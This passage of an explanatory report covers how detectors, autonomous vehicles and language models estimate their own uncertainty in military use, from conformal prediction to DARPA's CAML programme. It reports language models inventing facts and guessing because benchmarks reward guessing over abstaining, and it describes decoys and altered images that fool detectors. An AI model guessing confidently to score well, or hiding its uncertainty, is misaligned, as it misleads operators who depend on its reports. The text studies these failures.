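A detector with a respectable AUC can still accept many unfamiliar images. *TriScore* (2026) compares detectors on standard sets of small pictures, such as animals and handwritten digits. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, its own detector also accepted about 50% of unfamiliar ones, and two strong competing detectors accepted only slightly fewer.

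The detector can also miss an unknown object entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that common tests of object detectors don't reveal cases where the detector draws no box around an unknown object. Without a box, there is no score to correct and nothing to flag. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still listed both uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar-input detection as future work.

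### Abstention and its price

Once the software can estimate its uncertainty, it can abstain when that uncertainty is high. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by how many cases the software still answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

In the example of 500 detections, the software makes 180 errors if it answers everything, an error rate of 36%. If it abstains below a score of 0.8, it answers only the 200 detections scored at 0.9 and gets 60 of them wrong. That is an error rate of 30%, when an officer who believed the scores would have expected 10%. Abstaining leaves staff with 300 detections to check by hand and lowers the error rate on the rest by only six percentage points.

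Temperature scaling would bring the model's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy, but it might not reduce errors at the same operator workload. When there are only two labels, rescaling never changes which of two images has the higher score, so if the software abstains on the same number of images, it will abstain on the same ones as before. Reducing errors would require scores that better separate correct detections from incorrect ones.

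Some designs discard low-scoring detections. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026), which describes a chip for search-and-rescue drones, recommends this so that the drone wastes less time checking them and can search a larger area. That makes sense if most of the discarded detections are rocks and bushes, but people under vegetation are also likely to score low, and the drone would miss them.

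The software can also give a partial answer. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes an aircraft classifier that can assign belief to a group of similar types, so it can output "bomber or civilian airliner" until more evidence arrives. The crew of the *Vincennes* might have benefited from an identification that included more than one possibility, although they misread simpler data.

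### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns such partial answers into a method with a mathematical guarantee. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and interest has grown rapidly in the past decade. Instead of one label, the software gives a set of labels. The user picks an acceptable error rate *α*, and the method ensures that

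P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − *α*

The network can be badly calibrated and the guarantee still holds, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

In the simplest version, developers take *n* labelled calibration images that the network hasn't trained on. For each image, they compute an oddness score, which is 1 minus the softmax score of the true label. They sort these scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90% (*α* = 0.1), the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90.

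If that score is 0.85, the software includes every label whose oddness is at most 0.85, which means a softmax score of at least 0.15. For a new image that scores 0.55 for "tank", 0.30 for "truck" and 0.10 for "tractor", with the remaining 0.05 spread over other labels, the software outputs "tank or truck".

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its oddness score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. In 90 of those positions, the score is no larger than the threshold, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

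Pourkamali-Anaraki tested this on 759 frames from ERA, a collection of aerial videos, covering seven kinds of event. With a small network and only 261 calibration images, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time and had 1.7 labels on average. In the worst of 50 random splits, this fell to 84%, partly because each test used only 112 images. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tried a harder problem, sorting satellite images from around the world into 62 classes. Its sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%, and had a median of about seven labels. Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions, even though the method had calibration images from every region.

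The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that it doesn't hold for individual classes. If 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks, the sets could omit the correct label for every tank and still contain the correct label for 99% of all vehicles.

### What happens over the snowy forest

The guarantee depends on a condition statisticians call exchangeability, which roughly means that no one could tell the new cases from the calibration cases if the two were shuffled together. Combat breaks this assumption because armies move to new terrain and meet new equipment, and they rarely have labelled pictures of either. Even over the desert, the guarantee can fail if the mix of vehicles changes, as *Pitfalls* found when it changed how often each label appeared in its test data.

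*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how much a recogniser can depend on a vehicle's surroundings. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in two standard sets of radar images and trained networks on the ground that remained. On MSTAR, which shows ten types of military vehicle, the network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle, it was correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

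That shortcut fails when the ground changes. With the vehicles left in, a network trained on two simple scenes of ATRNet-STAR was 96.8% accurate on those scenes and 22.8% accurate on three new ones. When Shaya hid the background in training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been making the network less accurate there. The background can also affect confidence. Zhang and Su found that a detector's confidence when detecting the same person changed when they swapped the infrared background.

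Suppose the developers of the desert drone had fitted a temperature on desert images, so that detections scored 0.9 were right 90% of the time there. If the software still gives scores of 0.9 over the forest, where it is right 30% of the time, those scores are too high by 0.6. The Air Force's experimental recogniser had a gap of about this size. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on 3D object detection, notes that corrections like this temperature work better than calibration during training when the data is familiar, but fail when it is unfamiliar.

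An ensemble may not help, because all five networks learned from the same desert pictures. If they all rely on pale ground as a cue, they can agree on a wrong answer. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starts, and accuracy on the new scenes varied by only about one percentage point. The study doesn't report whether the three versions of each network made the same mistakes, but new random starts clearly didn't stop the networks from relying on the shortcut.

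Unfamiliar-input detection is the most likely to work here, since snow looks very different from sand. But if it works, it will probably flag almost every image. That usefully tells the operator that the drone is outside its competence boundary, but not which of its boxes are right. The detector also can't help when branches hide a vehicle so well that the software never draws a box around it.

Abstention can fail in two ways. If the software's confidence scores stay high when most of its answers are wrong, it keeps giving those answers. If the scores drop sharply, it passes nearly everything to analysts, who must then review the hours of footage it was supposed to spare them.

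Conformal sets would fail without warning the operator. They would still include only labels that score at least 0.15. If the true label scores less than that in half of the forest images, the sets would miss it half the time, while the display still shows 90% coverage.

Choosing a better model in advance is difficult too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models for satellite and aerial images under simulated changes in conditions. Models that performed almost identically on clean images became less accurate and less well calibrated, and their ranking changed. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting a detector to infrared improves its accuracy but often makes it less robust to changed conditions.

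The direct remedy is to recalibrate on images from the new place. For the drone, 99 labelled pictures of vehicles in the snowy forest would restore the 90% guarantee for similar flights. But someone would first have to find out what was really under the trees in each picture.

A simpler safeguard uses flight data the system already has. Shaya found that accuracy fell from 57% to 39% to 26% as the gap between the radar's viewing angle and the nearest angle in the training data grew from 15 to 30 to 45 degrees. The network's answers gave little sign of this. In one test, the training data lacked ten types of vehicle at the test angle, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as a type it had seen at that angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although the study recorded only labels, not scores. Since the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests passing a case to an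 analyst whenever the gap is large. Nobody has yet shown how many errors this rule would prevent, but it doesn't depend on the network's own confidence. A drone could compare the season and terrain with its training records in the same way.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

Calibrated confidence describes how often detections with a given score were right in the past, but an enemy can make new detections with that score less reliable. Suppose that of 100 detections scored at 0.9, 90 are real tanks. The enemy then puts out 90 decoys that also score 0.9. Only 90 of the 190 detections are now real tanks, so 47% are right, but the unchanged software still displays 0.9.

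A good decoy can also defeat the other methods because it resembles a familiar target. The networks in an ensemble agree on it, the unfamiliar-input detector accepts it, and the conformal set may contain only the label "tank". The same failure can occur without deliberate deception. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how classifiers often give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown objects that look like known ones.

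Camouflage has the opposite effect, lowering the score or preventing detection. It can also cause a confident error by making one kind of vehicle look like another. A third form of deception alters the input itself. Researchers have shown that small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a network give a wrong label a high score.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions versions of conformal prediction that keep their guarantee when inputs have been altered or conditions have shifted. These guarantees generally hold only for changes up to a size the designers assumed, and an enemy may make larger ones. A second kind of sensor may be a better check, because something that looks like a tank to a camera won't necessarily look like one to radar. This check would still need to be tested against decoys,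 since an enemy who knows about both sensors can try to fool both.

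## How can an autonomous vehicle judge whether it will complete its mission?

Better scores on single images help an analyst who is looking for tanks, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a self-driving supply vehicle will reach a forward position. Missing one ditch can end the mission, while most of the vehicle's other mistakes don't matter. If its software mistakes a bush for a rock, for example, the vehicle still steers around it.

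Mistakes on one stretch of a route also affect later stretches. Dust on the camera makes every later stretch harder, and a wrong turn leads onto ground that nobody planned for. Frasca and colleagues' robot multiplies the chances of its steps, a calculation that leaves out these effects. For a vehicle with a 98% chance of crossing each of 40 stretches, multiplying gives about a 45% chance of finishing, but this assumes that the stretches are independent. Whether the vehicle finishes depends on terrain, weather, sensors and the deadline together, so it has to assess the mission as a whole. It can do so by simulating the mission or by comparing it with earlier ones.

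### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

DARPA launched Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) in 2019 because autonomous systems could not alert users when a change in weather or lighting had affected their performance. It wanted systems that continuously assess themselves and report the result in an easily understood form. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems won contracts totaling $20.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. DARPA planned three years of research and a year of demonstrations.

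The solicitation, which survives in a third-party copy, StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, called for a system that would keep a memory of the conditions it had met and summarise its own behaviour as rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". The system would use the memory and the rules to produce competency statements, which describe in plain terms how it will go about a task and how well it is likely to do. The contractors would demonstrate these capabilities on military platforms.

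DARPA illustrated the idea with a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, its true accuracy in those conditions is very probably above 94%, so it is still the better car. The passenger mainly needs to know whether those 99 attempts included rain as heavy as tonight's, which the number of attempts doesn't show.

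The published results are modest. BAE Systems worked with MIT on MindfuL, software that audits a machine-learning system. Its first release could detect when the system met an environment it had not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. This is closer to the unfamiliar-input detection used in target recognition than to a forecast of mission success. Charles River Analytics, also funded by CAML, describes its ALPACA project, which tested a competency-aware agent on robot navigation, including in a simple grid world with slippery ground. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, and its summary page, *CAML*, gives no results from the planned demonstrations on military platforms.

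### Outcome assessment: simulating the mission first

The method with the clearest published mathematics is outcome assessment. It is part of a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, set out at length. The vehicle proceeds as follows:

1. The operator sets the worst acceptable result, *z\**. This could be arriving exactly on the deadline.
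2. The vehicle simulates the mission many times with its current plan and records the result *z* of each run. The runs differ because the simulator includes chance events.
3. It computes the average surplus, *U*, and the average shortfall, *L*, counting a run as zero in whichever average it doesn't belong to.
4. It combines the two into a score between −1 and 1.
5. It turns the score into words for the operator.

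In symbols, with both averages taken over all the runs:

U = average of max(z − z\*, 0)

L = average of max(z\* − z, 0)

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The published formula also raises *U* and *L* to a power *k*, which controls how sensitive the score is around zero. The version here uses *k* = 1.

Planning software already computes an average result for its plan, but that average can be good even when a few runs are disastrous. It also doesn't include the operator's standard for an acceptable result. Measuring how far results exceed that standard separately from how far they fall short accounts for both the disastrous runs and the standard.

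Suppose the supply vehicle simulates its route ten times. In eight runs it arrives with 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 minutes to spare, and in the other two it is 10 and 20 minutes late. The surpluses add up to 90 minutes and the shortfalls to 30. Dividing each by the ten runs gives *U* = 9 and *L* = 3, so the score is (9 − 3) / (9 + 3) = 0.5. The table compares this with three variations.

| Simulated runs | On time | *U* | *L* | Score |
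|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten runs above | 8 of 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Same runs, deadline 10 minutes earlier | 6 of 10 | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Same eight good runs, other two 45 minutes late | 8 of 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One run 27 minutes early, nine runs 1 minute late | 1 of 10 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A study of operators, described below, labelled scores from 0.25 to 0.75 "good", scores around zero "fair" and scores from −0.25 to −0.75 "bad". On that scale, making the deadline ten minutes earlier changes the rating from "good" to "bad", even though the vehicle and the road are the same. The score should change in this case, because the competence boundary depends on the purpose.

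The last row is more worrying because a vehicle that misses its deadline nine times in ten gets the same "good" as one that meets it eight times in ten. Its one very early arrival outweighs nine slightly late ones. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that quite different sets of results can produce the same score. For missions that simply succeed or fail, they suggest comparing the chances of success and failure and ignoring the size of the margins. The first row would then score 0.6 and the last −0.8. However, this method treats a vehicle that is one minute late the same as one that never arrives.

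A destroyed vehicle has no arrival time, so someone has to decide how many minutes late to count it. In the third row, counting the two failures as 45 minutes late instead of 10 and 20 lowers the report from "good" to "fair". Choosing that number is a judgment about what a vehicle is worth, and an operator who sees only the label won't know who made it.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal before a pursuer caught it. They gave it the best possible plan for each of three road networks and simulated each network 1,000 times. The score indicated no chance of success on the network where the vehicle could not get past the pursuer, and was much higher on the one with several escape routes. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean poor planning. Here the missions were hard, and the right response would be to send something else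 or change the task.

### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

The vehicle could repeat the simulation every few seconds during the mission, but that would use a lot of onboard computing power, mostly to confirm that nothing had changed. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* describes a variant that repeats the simulation only after something unexpected happens.

The first simulation produces a score and a forecast of what the vehicle should observe at each moment. During the mission, the vehicle compares each observation with the forecast using a surprise index. The index adds up the probabilities of all the observations that were less likely than the one the vehicle made, so a low value means a big surprise. If the index falls below 0.05, the vehicle simulates the rest of the mission from where it is and reports a new score.

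Suppose the forecast for one point on the route gives a 60% chance of no craters in view, 25% of one, 11% of two, 3% of three and 1% of four. If the vehicle sees one crater, the probabilities of the less likely outcomes add up to 11 + 3 + 1 = 15%, and it carries on. If it sees two, they add up to 4%, and it reassesses. The vehicle can also reassess when conditions are better than forecast, for example when it finds no craters where the map shows them.

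The test was a simulated delivery to one of three goals across a grid with craters, which damaged the robot, and patches of dust, which made its movements erratic. The dust generally lay near the craters, so it could send the robot into them. The robot attempted 100 deliveries in each condition and headed for whichever goal had the best score. While the map stayed accurate, the method worked equally well with or without reassessment, and both versions delivered more than a robot that chose goals at random. When the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge, the version that reassessed delivered significantly more than the other two. In a second test, its confidence also fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

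In these tests the robot used the scores itself, with no operator involved. Trials with people and on real robots were the next step.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from the robot's own programming, whereas simulation requires a model of the world. Any navigation program relies on assumptions, such as that the camera images are current, that the wheels drive straight and that nothing else in the area moves. If the robot can detect which of these have stopped being true, it has early evidence that its plan will fail.

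The designers list the assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, to test each one while the robot works. Because they are bound to miss some assumptions, they add progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered. Then they run the robot under good and bad conditions. For each moment, they record the checkers' readings and how long the rest of the task took compared with the planner's estimate.

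During a new task, the robot finds the recorded moments whose readings are most similar to its current ones. Suppose it has been driving for 60 seconds and its planner estimates another 40. In three similar past moments, the rest of the task took 1.5, 2 and 4 times as long as planned. The predicted totals are 60 + 60 = 120 seconds, 60 + 80 = 140 and 60 + 160 = 220. If the limit is 150 seconds, two of the three totals fall within it, so with equal weights the robot would report a 67% chance of success. The real method gives closer matches more weight.

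Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, one looking for its charger and one in a maze, and on a real robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. In the charger task, the number of broken assumptions per second correlated strongly with how long the robot took (coefficients between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four layouts). In all three tasks, by halfway through the time allowed, the method distinguished with high accuracy between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. The assumption checkers were most useful early on, when the progress checkers had little to measure.

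Self-assessment takes a lot of work to program, however. The program that drove the robot to its charger took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. A military vehicle depends on many more assumptions than a robot on a table, and the designers would have to revise the checkers whenever they changed the driving software.

### Assessing the assessment

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, found that a robot arm's predicted chances of success were poorly calibrated. They added a second model that estimates whether the first model's prediction is correct, based on how closely the current readings resemble the training data, the confidence level of that prediction, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is done.

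The table gives two measures used earlier for image recognisers: the expected calibration error (lower is better) and the AUC (higher is better).

| Method | Charger: error | Charger: AUC | Arm: error | Arm: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| First assessment, more training data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| Second assessment | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

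The AUC figures in the last row measure something different from the others. The first assessment has to separate successes from failures, while the second has to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The arm's rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore means that the robot could usually identify which of its predictions were likely to be wrong, not that it became that much better at predicting failure. This is arguably what an operator most needs to know.

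A simple rescaling of the first assessment also cut the charger robot's calibration error to 0.7%, so the second model's improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. The rescaling barely changed the AUC, however, so the second model mainly helps by identifying doubtful forecasts. For each task, the training and test data came from a single collection of runs, with faults such as camera noise, so the figures don't show how well the second assessment would work after a kind of damage that nobody had recorded.

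### What operators did with a robot's self-assessment

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested outcome assessment with 155 participants recruited online, who had to get a simulated robot across a grid. They could drive the robot or let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort the mission. Craters ended the task at once, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the area around the robot and the places it had already explored.

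Before each task in the reporting conditions, participants saw a sentence saying that the robot had "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good" confidence in reaching the goal. For some participants, the label came from 100 simulations of that task. For others, the software picked it at random, to imitate a robot that assesses itself badly. Everyone also did a group of tasks without confidence reports. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well and others had one that chose half its moves at random. Participants lost five bonus points for failing, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each step they drove by hand, so they had a reason to let a capable robot drive.

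(The scoring formula printed in the paper can't produce a negative number, so it could never have given a "bad" report. Since informed participants did see "bad" reports, this looks like a misprint, and the formula given above is the one from Israelsen and colleagues.)

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none (Cramér's *V* = 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). They also aborted missions more often when the robot gave a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been abandoned missions rather than completed ones. That would often still benefit an army, because it keeps the vehicle.

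The reports raised participants' ratings of the robot's capability and reliability slightly, but not significantly (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25), whereas good driving by the robot raised both by at least one standard deviation. The reports did clearly change how much participants relied on the robot. Participants did more of the driving after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more of it to the robot after a "good" one. An honest "very bad" report ought to lower trust, so there is no reason to want reports to raise trust across the board.

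The most important result for safety is Conlon and colleagues' observation that participants tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. They didn't test whether random reports caused more failures than no reports, but it is easy to see how random reports could. The tasks were short, nobody was in danger, and the participants weren't soldiers, so the effects may differ in size in the field. Still, participants who had only a partial map and a confidently worded sentence to go on mostly followed the sentence, and a vehicle's operator will often have no more evidence than that.

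### When the real hazard isn't in the simulator

A forecast covers only the dangers that its designers thought to include. Suppose the supply vehicle's simulator gives it an 80% chance of arriving on time but leaves out ambushes, which would end 30% of such missions. The vehicle's true chance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Running 10,000 simulations instead of ten would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for the missing ambushes. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) states that a robot's confidence in itself is worth trusting only if it reflects how well the robot's models and data fit the task.

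Besides simulated outcomes, Israelsen and colleagues' framework would score the quality of the planning algorithm, how well the model matches the real world, how well the vehicle's goals match the user's, and the vehicle's past record. The score for the real-world match would expose an ambush missing from the model. But they work out detailed calculations only for the outcomes and the planning algorithm, and they describe the real-world match as hard to compute.

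Reassessing after a surprise helps with some omissions. If a bridge on the map has collapsed, the vehicle can notice when it gets there. However, the published test was favourable because the robot's model had exactly the same rules of movement as the simulated world, and only its map was out of date. The trigger also monitored craters and dust, which were the things that changed. A vehicle set up that way would not react to a jammed navigation signal until the jamming affected something it was monitoring, and no vehicle that relies on surprise would react to a buried mine before it exploded.

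Cao and colleagues tested assumption-alignment tracking on problems it had not been prepared for. In one run, they damaged the simulated robot's steering more severely than in any training run, so that it drove in circles when it tried to go straight. The checkers detected a problem, but the robot kept predicting that it would reach its charger in time, because none of the recorded cases was severe enough to show what such damage led to. Its confidence fell only after a long delay.

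In another run, a person moved each block just before the robot arm could grasp it. The checker meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly, and the forecast based only on assumptions predicted success for the whole minute this lasted. The forecast that also used progress checkers predicted failure after 30 to 40 seconds because the arm wasn't making progress. These were single runs, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. The person moving the blocks is also the closest any of these experiments came to including an enemy.

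Progress checkers are therefore a valuable backup, since they can catch problems that no one foresaw. But they work only on hazards that slow a vehicle before stopping it. A vehicle that drives at a steady speed into an ambush has excellent readings until the first shot, and an enemy has good reason to set the ambush where the road looks easy.

The second assessment might have caught the steering damage, because one of its four inputs is how far the current readings are from the training data. It would miss a hazard that no checker detects, because the readings would then look normal.

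The vehicle could partly remedy this by stating its assumptions along with its confidence, for example an 80% chance of arriving on time, provided that the bridge is standing and nobody attacks. A commander who had read that morning's intelligence on ambushes could then discount the figure, which the vehicle could not do. CAML had similar aims, since DARPA wanted systems that could communicate the factors affecting their behaviour and their chance of success under specific conditions. Participants in Conlon and colleagues' study were given only a single label, so the study can't show whether people would read the conditions or just the number.

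## Can a language model tell a military staff what it does not know?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text by predicting one piece after another. It can add a condition such as "provided that the bridge is standing" to a plan even if the bridge was never built, and the sentence will look as convincing as it would for a real bridge. Staff officers therefore need some sign of doubt that doesn't depend on how well the text reads.

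### What staffs use language models for

The best-documented case is Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses at the Pentagon in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System. Gupta reported in April 2026 that the platform included prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He also reported that the Pentagon was phasing Claude out after a dispute with Anthropic, while making Maven its main AI system.

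Some soldiers build their own assistants. Field Artillery Professional Bulletin's *Designing AI Integration* (2026) describes a group that gave Claude a list of standing instructions and worked examples from reference documents. One instruction tells the model to pause and ask for clarification if information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. This instruction to abstain works only if the model detects the problem. COA-GPT, an experimental system, drafts courses of action (alternative plans). Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns that staffs may rely too much on such a system's numbers, as American leaders did with body counts in Vietnam.

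Three kinds of error matter most in this work. The best known is hallucination, in which a model invents a fact, such as a bridge load limit that appears in no document. Staffs that use models to analyse accidents should expect some hallucinations. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models on analysing radiotherapy safety incidents and found invented or inaccurate information in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for OpenAI's o3.

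Stale data is harder to detect, because the answer can match its source and still be wrong. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have begun with an outdated entry. The third error is a plan that can't be carried out. In an Air Force exercise, software proposed infrared-guided weapons for use in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Such a plan fails because the weapon won't find its target, even though every statement in the plan may be true.

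### Three ways to get a confidence estimate

**Token probabilities** come from inside the model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token *m* | all earlier tokens)

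The probability a language model assigns to an answer measures how likely the model is to produce that wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose an officer asks what a bridge can carry, and the model gives "60 tonnes" a probability of 0.5, "sixty tonnes" 0.3 and "40 tonnes" 0.2. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the probability of that meaning is 0.8. If the model's training text was wrong about the bridge, even that higher figure would mislead the officer.

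Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaled them to sum to 1. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Neither method suits a ten-page operations order, in which one paragraph may be wrong and the rest right.

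**Asking the model** to state its confidence as a percentage is easier than reading confidence from inside the model, and it works with any product. But the percentage is more generated text, and nothing ties it to how often the model is right. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read from inside the model, although careful prompting produced well-calibrated percentages for short answers.

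A language model's forecasts of how people will perform can be much too optimistic. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that students would get each step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 0.33 on average, and by 0.47 when it had more context. They also barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong. A staff that asks whether a tired battalion can reach a river by dawn needs a similar forecast, and adding background documents may not improve it.

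**Checking agreement** means asking the same question several times and treating different answers as a sign of uncertainty. This can catch pure guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

Agreement measures how stable the answers are, however, and a model can be consistently wrong. GPT-4.1's inflated forecasts were strongly correlated from one run to the next (about 0.77). When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. Checking for agreement also cannot detect outdated data. If the only document on file lists a building as a barracks, the model can answer "barracks" every time, even if the building's use has since changed.

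### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts first to training on large collections of text. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but it can't infer a person's birthday from other facts. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate it would have if used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. For facts with no pattern, the sorting error rate is close to 50%, so the rate of false statements can approach 100%. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

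That result applies to models before developers refine them, but it is still discouraging for military staffs, who often ask about one-off details, such as where a particular unit was last Tuesday. Giving the model relevant documents helps, but it can still guess when they don't contain the answer.

Later training could teach models to abstain instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty *L*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

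guessing: *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

abstaining: 0

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

They propose choosing a threshold *t*, setting the penalty at *t* / (1 − *t*), and stating both in the question. The expected score of a guess then simplifies to (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows what a guess is worth under different penalties. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

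| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Without a penalty, the guessing model scores 70 and the abstaining model 60. If each wrong answer loses one point, the guessing model's score falls to 40, and if each loses three, it falls to −20, while the abstaining model still scores 60. A procurement office that compares products on accuracy alone would buy the model that guesses.

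Human ratings, like tests, can discourage a model from expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that many developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from test scores. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which presumably has a commercial interest in the fault being fixable rather than inherent. Their remedy is still worth trying in defence, where the harm from an error is often easier to judge than in a general chatbot. The threshold can vary with the purpose, as a competence boundary does. For the coordinates of a target, a staff might demand 0.99, which means a penalty of 99.

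### Do newer models abstain?

Some language models can say when they do not know something, but models differ greatly in how reliably they do so. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with 200 invented microbe names. The prompt told the models they could answer "NA" for an unknown species, but they still made up an answer 33.6% of the time overall. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

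The last figure is a concern because a unit that loses its network connection may have to fall back on a small model. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, since GPT-5-nano is a small member of its family and had the best one. The spread also suggests that developers can do a lot to improve abstention even while the popular tests reward guessing. But an invented name is a fairly easy case. A model that rejects fictional microbes may still give the old location of an enemy brigade that moved last week, because the brigade is real and there is plenty of text about it.

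In a follow-up published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried an agreement check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. With the check, all four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the safer version of each model would rank lower on accuracy.

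The same paper gives a real example of this. On those questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, and it scored higher once the questions included a stated penalty for errors. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact rates are dated. A force would need to run such tests on the version it uses, with questions from its own work.

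### What readers take from the text

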